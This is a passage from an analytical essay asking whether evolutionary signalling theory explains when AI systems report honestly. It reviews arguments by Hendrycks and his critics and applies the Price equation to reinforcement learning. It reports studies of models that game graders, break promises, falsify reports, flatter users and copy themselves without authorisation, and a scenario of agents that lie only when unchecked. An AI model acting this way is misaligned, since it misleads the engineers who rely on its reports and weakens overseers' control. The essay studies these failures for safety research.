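In animals, natural selection does this shaping. Critics of the analogy say that AI development differs so much from natural selection that conclusions about animals don't carry over, but they disagree about what this means for honesty. Some expect AI systems to be more obliging than wild animals, because people choose which systems to keep. Others expect them to be less honest than people, because training doesn't need the shortcut that made some people honest. Both sides set out to address whether evolution can be used to predict what AI systems will be like, not to criticise signalling theory, and their views on honesty follow from that.

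### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

The hopeful case is a reply to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates them: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics to later generations, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions don't mention genes or living things, and AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies adapt AI systems to many uses, developers carry successful features over into new versions, and some systems win far more users than others.

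Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI as selfish, even if it has no bad motive, when it helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

A scenario that Hendrycks calls speculative shows how this might happen. Companies give their agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law" or "don't lie". A less scrupulous company changes the first constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has all the options of a law-abiding agent plus some profitable illegal ones, so it performs better and rivals copy it. Meanwhile, overseers who have found nothing to correct for months stop checking, because checking is expensive. One careful developer can't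 prevent this, since less careful ones will outcompete it.

The same reasoning applies to a constraint against lying. An agent that makes false reports only when nobody will check has all the options of an honest agent and one more. But the extra option is valuable only while people believe the agent, and signalling theory is largely about when receivers stop believing. The overseers in the scenario become less careful over time but never learn to distrust the agents. A formal model would have to specify how fast carelessness and distrust each grow. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized the paper soon after it appeared for offering only verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology has many models it could have used.

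### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to predict what AI systems will be like. The conditions don't specify where new variants come from or what determines which of them survive, so a population of wild dogs and a population of dogs in a kennel can both meet them.

The two philosophers describe what the conditions leave out using the idea of a Darwinian space, which comes from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension of this abstract space measures one way an evolving population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully individuals copy their traits. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, or whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather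 than luck. Many populations are marginal cases. For example, an empire can outgrow its neighbours without having anything like offspring, and most computer viruses multiply without mutating.

AI development differs from the textbook case in at least four ways.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate changes |
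| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From any earlier system, including a competitor's |
| What determines which variants survive | Conditions that nobody chose | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development counts as natural selection in Lewontin's broad sense, but so does dog breeding. The claim that natural selection produces selfishness is true only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that this difference does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold. But it greatly affects which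 traits spread, and their objection here is sound.

### Domestication

A population of animals is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case, because most choose their own mates. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness.

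Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and copying itself with slight changes. They also expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit. They don't claim that domesticated systems are always safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could do the same with AI weapons.

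They also don't think commercial competition must undo the benefits of domestication. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards, and accidents damage reputations. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

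But an air crash is hard to hide, whereas a false report may go unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Dog breeders knew nothing about genes, but they could see whether a dog bit people. A grader who reads a coding agent's report can't tell whether it is true without checking the work. Domestication should favour honest reports if graders check, but otherwise it will favour reports that look honest.

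Docility doesn't solve this problem, because a docile system can still be unreliable if it tells people what they want to hear. Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems obedient, helpful and even annoyingly sycophantic.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. For the process to count as Darwinian, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a reasonable reply to fears of a scheming AI, but it doesn't cover false reports that graders reward by mistake, because those can spread without any selfishness to begin with.

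### Does a language model have anything to gain?

Boudry addressed deception more directly in the later *What Does AI Want?*, accepting that deception in biology needs no conscious intention but arguing that something must be at stake. The genes for a moth's deceptive wing markings become more or less common depending on whether the markings work. Once a language model has been released, its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives any particular user. Boudry concludes that language models show only the appearance of deception, which they learned from human writing.

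In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that for deception to evolve, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and advantageous in the environment where selection takes place. Boudry thinks deceptiveness is currently a disadvantage, because AI companies retrain models that deceive.

The point about released models is a good one, and it raises the same difficulty as the engineer's acceptance of a false report. During training, however, a model's outputs do affect which outputs it will produce later. Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems trying to survive. This is a reason to doubt that a language model will acquire an instinct for self-preservation, but not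 that training can establish a misleading way of reporting, since a model's parameters determine how it reports. Even in the moth's case, Boudry himself places the stake in the genes rather than in the moth.

### AI systems that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich make one important exception. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, they would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. Blind selection could then produce the selfish systems that Hendrycks fears. This isn't certain, because sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own development instead.

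A program called Tierra puts software under blind selection. Pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no human choosing between them. Boudry lists parasitism, deception and arms races among the results of such experiments. Signalling theory would apply to a population like this with little change, because the senders would have descendants to lose. Their signals wouldn't necessarily be honest, since the theory also explains how cheats survive.

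Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them, but that current techniques aren't close to causing it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two biologists and an AI researcher, are more worried. They cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this isn't evolution yet, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between controlled breeding and open evolution useful, but argue that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds.

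Müller and colleagues also doubt that controlled breeding is safe. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, evaluators can judge them only by their behaviour, which limits testing for rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a dog that turns vicious one day in a thousand can harm only the people near it, while a rare AI failure could be catastrophic.

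### The genome-bottleneck argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the pessimistic case in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask why natural selection sometimes produces people who genuinely care about being honest, rather than people who are honest only when it benefits them. Their answer depends partly on how little information a genome can hold.

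Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a language model's parameters in training, has no such shortage of space. The argument has six steps, and the evidence is much better for the early ones than for the later ones.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and natural selection can add only a little information to it per generation. | Measurement of the genome, and mathematical limits on the rate |
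| 2. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters with every batch of text, so it can store far more. | How training works |
| 3. Our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. | Conjecture about prehistory |
| 4. Genes couldn't encode a complete guide to lying, and building people who really cared about honesty was a simpler way to make them look honest. | Conjecture about how genes affect character |
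| 5. Gradient descent has less need for simple solutions, so it can store vast numbers of conversational patterns instead. | Evidence that it has the capacity, but conjecture about how it uses it |
| 6. Even if AIs trained in an environment exactly like that of early humans, we shouldn't expect them to become honest in the same way. | Inference from the other steps |

The difference in capacity is large. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, each of which can hold two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than a thousand times as much as the genome. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they "suspect" the difference matters here, and they accept that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions.

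One difficulty is that people don't inherit everything they know. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope estimates that a brain making two updates per second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. A small genome could therefore build a brain that learned when lying was safe, without containing a guide to lying. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that caring about honesty evolved before our ancestors could learn this. But then their argument relies heavily on its third step, the order of events in prehistory, for which they give no direct evidence.

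Another difficulty is that other animals also have small genomes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most of them don't resemble humans in their values. Lions, for example, routinely kill the cubs of other lions. They use this to argue that human values depended on unusual circumstances and are unlikely to appear again by default. The comparison also shows that a small genome isn't enough to produce a concern for honesty, so the bottleneck can only be part of the explanation.

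The fifth step also shows only what gradient descent could do. A model that can store a complete guide to lying can also store a complete guide to accurate reporting. Which one it learns depends on its data and on what graders reward. The argument is a good reason not to assume that training will produce genuine honesty, but it doesn't show that training will produce models that lie.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on genomes. Language models learn to predict what people write, and a model can predict what a drunk person or a loyal friend will say without being drunk or loyal. So if a model writes eloquently about why betrayal is wrong, that is poor evidence that it won't mislead anyone.

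### Two meanings of honesty

Yudkowsky and Soares mean more by honesty than signalling theory requires, since a gazelle can signal honestly without caring about the truth. The theory mostly explains why animals send true signals when false ones wouldn't benefit them, while Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with why some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying.

Their argument could therefore be correct without showing that the biologists' explanations fail for AI. If models don't care about honesty, the reliability of their reports depends even more on whether they gain by lying. Taylor and Bergen's games are consistent with this, since most of the models misrepresented their choices less often when a lie could not work. But the prompt gave the models their goal, so the games don't show how much they would otherwise care about honesty.

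The engineer can rely on a coding agent's report in ordinary cases if false reports usually go badly for whatever shapes the agent's behaviour. She has more reason to worry when nobody is likely to find out that a report is false. A person with a conscience may still tell the truth then, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems will lack that protection.

### Should we use evolution at all?

Pope argues against using evolution to predict how AI will develop. Pope is replying to people who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities like the one that took humans from stone tools to science. Pope attributes the human jump to culture. For most of evolutionary history, whatever an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let each human generation pass on some of what it had learned, and progress became vastly faster. AI developers don't train systems for billions of steps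 and then throw away the results after each tiny improvement, so the cause of the human jump is absent.

Pope draws the general conclusion that if we know what caused something in evolution, and AI development lacks that cause, then evolution gives us no evidence about whether it will happen to AI. In Pope's example, a company's cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this about their own cars, and would do better to study the cars they are building. Pope thinks AI researchers should likewise rely mostly on evidence from AI development.

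Pope's own reading of that evidence is hopeful. The essay compares eight techniques for making models behave as intended with eleven recent advances in capability, and Pope expects some interference between them but nothing catastrophic. This is a forecast about future systems, not an experimental result.

Researchers can test whether graders reward false reports and whether models make them when nobody checks. Both sides of the dispute about honesty should give good results on either question more weight than a comparison with dogs or early humans. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They warn against generic biological analogies and say that narrow ones can be useful but need care.

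This criticism weakens signalling theory less than it weakens most evolutionary analogies, because the theory doesn't depend on AI systems having an animal-like history. The students in Budapest had no evolved signals for their game, but a differential trade-off still made them more honest. The theory requires senders whose signals respond to gains and losses, and receivers who respond to those signals. Researchers can directly investigate whether an AI system and its users meet these conditions.

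Direct evidence is also limited, because experiments show how particular models behave in particular tests, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently elsewhere. Theory helps identify which other situations to worry about, such as those where a false report brings a high reward and is unlikely to be discovered.

### Where the views part

The opposed predictions about honesty depend on five questions.

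1. What does training select? Boudry and Friederich expect people to select the behaviour they want, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to find any pattern that scores well. The difference matters whenever a false report gets a high score. Researchers could measure how often this happens, perhaps with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how much selection changes a trait.

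2. What does lying cost? Boudry points to retraining as a penalty for deception. But retraining follows only if someone discovers the deception, and it changes the model's later behaviour rather than taking anything from the copy that made the false report.

3. What does copying change? In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and modify openly released models, so selection looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that dogs also had thousands of breeders, who bred them in many different directions. A separate problem arises when one company runs thousands of identical copies, all of which may make the same false report.

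4. What can receivers do? Wild dogs can only decide which gazelles to chase, but people can also decide which AI systems continue to exist. Müller and colleagues object that online platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters, and that deception makes it harder to tell which systems are safe.

5. What can people check? If an engineer can cheaply compare a report with the work it describes, she can rely on it without knowing whether the agent cares about the truth. If she can't, selection by people like her may favour agents that are merely convincing.

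## Does training select reports as natural selection selects signals?

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of a trait in a population changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for reinforcement learning, so in one precise sense, training does select reports as natural selection selects signals. But the similarity is limited, because the equation leaves out the receiver, and biologists' explanations of honesty rely heavily on receivers.

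### The Price equation for a model in training

Biologists using the equation usually count organisms, but Soubki and colleagues count input-output pairs, each made up of a prompt and one answer the model might give. On this account, the gazelle's counterpart is a single report that the coding agent might write in a given situation, rather than the agent or one of its copies. The population is all such reports, each present in proportion to its probability, and a training step changes the proportions.

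Let *p* be the probability of a pair before a training step and *p*′ its probability afterwards. Let *s* be the pair's score for some trait, for example 1 if the report is false and 0 if it is accurate. The trait level *T* is the average of *s* weighted by *p*, which in this example is the share of reports that are false. The reweighting *w* is *p*′/*p*, so a pair with a *w* of 1.2 has become 20% more likely. Probabilities add up to one before and after the step, so the average of *w* weighted by *p* is also one, provided the step gives no probability to an answer that had none.

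Write E for an average taken with the old probabilities. The new trait level is the sum of *p*′*s*′, where *s*′ is a pair's score after the step, and this sum equals E[*ws*′]. If Δ*s* is the change in a pair's score, then

Δ*T* = E[*ws*′] − E[*s*] = E[*ws*] − E[*s*] + E[*w*Δ*s*]

Since E[*w*] = 1, we can write E[*s*] as E[*w*]E[*s*]. The two terms before the last then match the definition of a covariance, and the result is the Price equation:

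Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w*Δ*s*]

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when pairs that show the trait tend to gain probability. The last term is transmission, which in animals covers cases where offspring differ from their parents, as after a mutation. For a written report it is zero, because a false report about a given piece of work is false whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission matters when researchers measure a trait inside the model, such as a pattern of activity that goes with some concept, because training can change how the model represents the concept.

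### Four reports

Suppose the coding agent has left one test failing and might write any of four reports, each with 25% probability. The grader can't see the tests and judges reports only by length, preferring shorter ones.

| Report | False? (*s*) | Before | *w* | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, explains which test fails and why | 0 | 25% | 0.4 | 10% |
| Short, admits that a test fails | 0 | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
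| Short, claims that all tests pass | 1 | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Short, claims that the fault is fixed | 1 | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |

E[*ws*] is (1.2 + 1.2)/4, or 0.6, and E[*s*] is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.1, and the share of false reports rises from 50% to 60%. The grader does not reward falsehood itself, since it treats the short honest report the same as the short false ones. False reports become more common because the grader favours short reports and explaining a failure takes space. If the grader keeps favouring short reports in the same way, the share of false reports approaches two-thirds, because the long report disappears and the other three, two of them false, are treated equally.

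Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking when a trait that the reward doesn't target spreads or dies out because it correlates with something the reward does favour. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues made a trait correlate with answer quality but didn't reward the trait itself. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

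A grader that reran the tests could reverse the result for the four reports. If it gave both honest reports a *w* of 1.3 and both false ones 0.7, the share of false reports would fall from 50% to 35%. Whether training selects honest reports therefore depends on the covariance in each case, which a developer with the logs could measure.

For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*)(*w*₁ − *w*₀), where *q* is the share of outputs with the trait, and *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the average reweightings with and without it. If *q* is zero, selection can't make the trait appear, so an agent that never writes a frank account of a failure won't start just because graders would reward one. Rare traits also spread slowly. With the same gap in *w*, a trait found in 30% of outputs gains about 21 times as many percentage points in a single step as one found in 1%.

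The starting model therefore matters a good deal, and *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that developers can influence the variants as well as the scoring, because the reward function evaluates only behaviour that the model tries. Unlike a dog breeder, who has to wait for a suitable puppy, a developer can put frank accounts of failure into the earlier training data.

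### A model that learned to follow wrong hints

To test the equation on a real language model, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control version, each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." The training hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight attempts at each question.

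The team measured sycophancy on 512 separate questions with wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint named that answer and when it named a different wrong one. By the end, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without hints.

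The threshold makes sense if the questions have four options, as the published example does. A hint that is right a quarter of the time is then no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is twice as good, so a model that can't reliably do the sum gains by following it. In signalling terms, the user here was the sender and the model was the receiver. The model learned to follow the user's signal because it gained by doing so, much as capuchins flee from alarm calls that are often false.

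This makes the experiment a slightly imperfect example of hitchhiking. Following hints produced correct answers, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make Belyaev's foxes tamer, so the habit was closer to a shortcut than to a trait carried along by selection for another. The experiment is still a warning for anyone who relies on an accurate grader. Unlike human raters, who sometimes reward flattery, the grader never rewarded wrong answers or agreement for its own sake, but training still produced a model that agreed with almost anything.

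The team used the Price equation to calculate the total change in sycophancy, and the result was within 0.033 of the change they measured directly. This agreement is a useful check on their sampling, but good sampling would almost guarantee it. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) explains that the equation describes change without assuming anything about its causes. Frank derives natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent from the same structure, which also applies to a single set of parameters with no population. The equation holds for both wild dogs and dogs in a kennel, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics.

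It also hides a large difference between training and natural selection inside *w*. A gazelle's reproductive success depends mostly on what happens to that gazelle and its relatives. All of a model's outputs come from the same parameters, so rewarding one answer changes the probability of others, which researchers call generalisation. In the sycophancy experiment, no answer to any of the 512 test questions was ever rewarded, yet the probabilities of those answers changed drastically. The Price equation records the effects of generalisation but doesn't predict them, and Soubki and colleagues present their method as a way to account for changes between versions of a model rather than to forecast them.

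### What makes a trait spread

Forecasting requires a theory of *w*. Van der Weij et al. propose one, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It breaks the change in how often a trait appears into the training pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure each pressure. They tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models, and used it to examine training against scheming. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task.

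*Physics of RL* illustrates this reasoning with a simpler model. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. Suppose training covers a hundred kinds of task. A trick for repairing databases earns reward only on database repairs, but the habit of asking what the grader will check might help with all hundred, so every kind of task would reinforce it. With enough variety, the habit comes to dominate in this model even if it is extremely rare at the start. This result depends on the assumption that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, which the paper proposes to measure next in real models.

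The prediction matters for reports because almost every task an agent performs for someone ends with a report. Varied training could spread the strategy of writing whatever will look right to the grader, because it works across many kinds of task. It could also spread accurate reporting, which works across many kinds of task if graders check.

### Reward-seeking

A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because it then behaves exactly like a model that wants to do what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

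The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of programming and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that its documents described the grader as rewarding, the copies were following the grader rather than the users. Capable models often recognise a prompt that states such preferences as a test, so the researchers used training documents instead, although a prompt would have been simpler.

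The team applied this to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When two other authorities conflicted in the documents, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over the run. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader rather than to authority in general.

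Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

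| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that changed its behaviour was that the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a test where refusing to falsify reports to a regulator has bad consequences for the model. Because the run had no safety training, these figures don't show how the released o3 behaves.

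This is stronger evidence for signalling theory than the games in which a prompt told models to maximise their points. Nobody gave the late checkpoint a goal of scoring well, but its honesty still depended on whether it thought honesty would benefit it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes how this can produce good behaviour. A model notices that it could rig the tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and decides not to. A biologist would recognise this as a signal kept honest by the threat of a loss.

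A reward-seeking model can change its signals much faster than an animal can. A gazelle's stotting reflects what worked against the wild dogs its ancestors met, and it takes generations to change. A reward-seeking model can change its reports as soon as it revises its estimate of who is scoring them. If it concludes that nobody is scoring its report to the engineer, its past honesty gives her little evidence that this report is honest.

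How common such models are is unclear. Meinke, who worked on both the o3 experiment and Trait Selection Decomposition, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, so Meinke's wording seems too strong, though a failure on one model doesn't overturn the o3 result. The toy model suggests that Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the habit, but this is an after-the-fact explanation that needs testing.

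### When the receiver doesn't adapt

An honest equilibrium lasts because each side would respond if the other changed. Females that meet too many bluffing males stop accepting displays, which removes the benefit of bluffing. In the earlier mating example, this feedback keeps false displays at half of the total and stops them from spreading to every low-quality male.

Developers often hold the grader fixed during a training run, so it can't learn to discount false reports as predators can learn to ignore false signals. If it gives full marks whenever an agent reports that the tests pass, false reports score as well as true ones, and on difficult tasks they are much easier to produce. Their share can therefore keep rising, and an AI system can finish training with a way of reporting that no animal population could sustain for long. The collapse of trust that signalling theory predicts would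 then come after release, among engineers, whose distrust has no effect on the agent unless the developer hears about it and retrains the agent.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the developers noticed a problem with their grading and changed it. They trained a model to investigate other models and report any bad behaviour it found. They first rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, and then for detecting behaviour they had planted in the target model. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They then switched to a judge that compared two investigations of the same target, and used targets with nothing planted in them for half of the training, to teach the auditor not to raise false alarms.

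With those changes, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. Comparing investigations made the reward harder to exploit, but Rosu and Wang found they also needed the innocent targets to keep false alarms rare. If every target is guilty, an accusation is never wrong and carries no information. Adding innocent targets made the payoff from an accusation depend on whether it was true, which is close to what a signalling theorist would recommend.

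Here the developers adapted as receivers do in nature, but faster than natural selection could and with an understanding that it lacks. They could also see what had gone wrong, because they had deliberately introduced the behaviour and knew which reports were true. A developer who doesn't know which reports in a training run are true lacks this advantage.

### Can developers train in common interest?

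A developer who writes the selection criterion can also try to change what the sender wants, which no receiver in the wild can do. Signalling theorists usually take senders' preferences as given and work out which signals follow. Among animals, common interest depends on circumstances such as kinship. If training can create common interest, much of the rest of the theory matters less.

The economics paper *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models a trainer who can train an agent in some situations but not in others. The agent behaves as instructed where it was trained and follows its own bias elsewhere, but training also shifts that bias. Examples of such agents include AI, new employees and children. Gao and Wolitzky find that the best training usually overcorrects.

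A much simpler case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent overrates its work by 10 points, and half of any correction carries over to untrained situations. Training it to be exactly right where graders can check leaves it overrating its work by 5 points elsewhere. Training it to underrate its work by 2 points where graders can check is a correction of 12 points, which leaves it overrating its work by 4 points elsewhere. If both kinds of situation matter equally and harm equals the square of the error, total harm falls from 25 to 20. Overcorrecting by more than 2 points would make total harm rise again.

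Gao and Wolitzky also find that the advantage of overcorrection depends on what the developer knows. An agent's flexible preferences help training if the developer knows which biases are possible and full alignment is among the possibilities. Otherwise flexibility can be harmful, and a sufficiently cautious developer may do best to undercorrect or not to train at all. Whether training creates common interest therefore depends largely on how it generalises.

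The most encouraging evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

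A narrower version of the experiment is a better test of generalisation. The 5% came entirely from conversations about health, but the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on code and of deceptive reasoning. The broader training also helped the model keep more of its good behaviour when the team later trained it to give bad medical advice.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also found that improvements carried over. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

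Other work suggests that the kind of training matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

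Controlling the scores doesn't give a developer control over everything the model learns. Developers often train a model to imitate answers written by another model, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that survived when developers removed the answers that displayed them. For two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, the main cause was the teacher. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the trait, but leaving those prompts out did not. Both misleading and honest ways of reporting might pass from one model to the next in the same way.

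The larger problem with the encouraging results is that they don't show why the models behaved better. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment evaluations because it works out what the evaluations reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model may want to inform people, or it may have learned that graders now care about truthfulness. The health-only result fits either explanation, since beliefs about graders can generalise as easily as values can. Resistance to harmful training is harder to explain by beliefs alone, though Jagadeesh and colleagues say further work is needed to isolate its source. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the model believes that its grader rewards something other than honesty, or that nobody is grading.

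### Selection between developers

Training changes how often people receive false reports, and so does selection in the market, where customers choose between models from competing developers. The Price equation can describe both levels at once. At the market level, each member of the population is a model, *s* is its share of false reports, and *w* is the change in its market share. The covariance then measures selection by customers, and the transmission term contains whatever training does to each model in the meantime.

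Suppose two models each have half the market, and 10% of one's reports are false compared with 20% of the other's. On average, 15% of the reports a customer receives are false. Customers like the less honest model's confidence, and its market share grows to 60%. Over the same period, both developers improve their training and cut their rates of false reports by 5 percentage points, to 5% and 15%. The average is now 11%, because customers' choices raised it by 1 point and training lowered it by 5. Market pressure against honesty therefore offsets some of the improvement from training and gives developers a reason to improve less, but it doesn't guarantee that reports get worse.

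*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, examines what might happen if developers trained models directly on success with an audience. They trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts to win over audiences simulated by other language models. In the results they highlight, the models made more false claims as their competitive success increased.

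| Setting | Gain in success | Increase in falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. The increases are relative to the models' starting rates, so the very large figure for social media doesn't mean that most posts were false.

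El and Zou's results support Hendrycks's worry about competition better than a verbal argument can, but like his scenario of careless overseers, they involve selection by a receiver that doesn't adapt. The simulated customers judged a pitch by reading it. They never received the product, so they couldn't discover a lie, complain about it or avoid the seller next time. The experiment also trained models on what audiences liked, rather than letting audiences drive less honest developers out of business. It is good evidence of what audiences reward when they can't check a claim. An engineer is in a better position than those audiences, because if software crashes the day after an agent called it finished, the engineer can tell that the report was wrong.

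### Experiments that would settle it

The most useful experiment would apply Højmark and colleagues' method to a model trained as Jagadeesh and colleagues trained theirs. Researchers would train one copy on documents stating that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and another on documents stating that its grader rewards honesty. If both copies kept their promises, the training would have created something like common interest. If only the second copy did, the model would be honest because it expected honesty to be rewarded, and developers would have to keep rewarding it.

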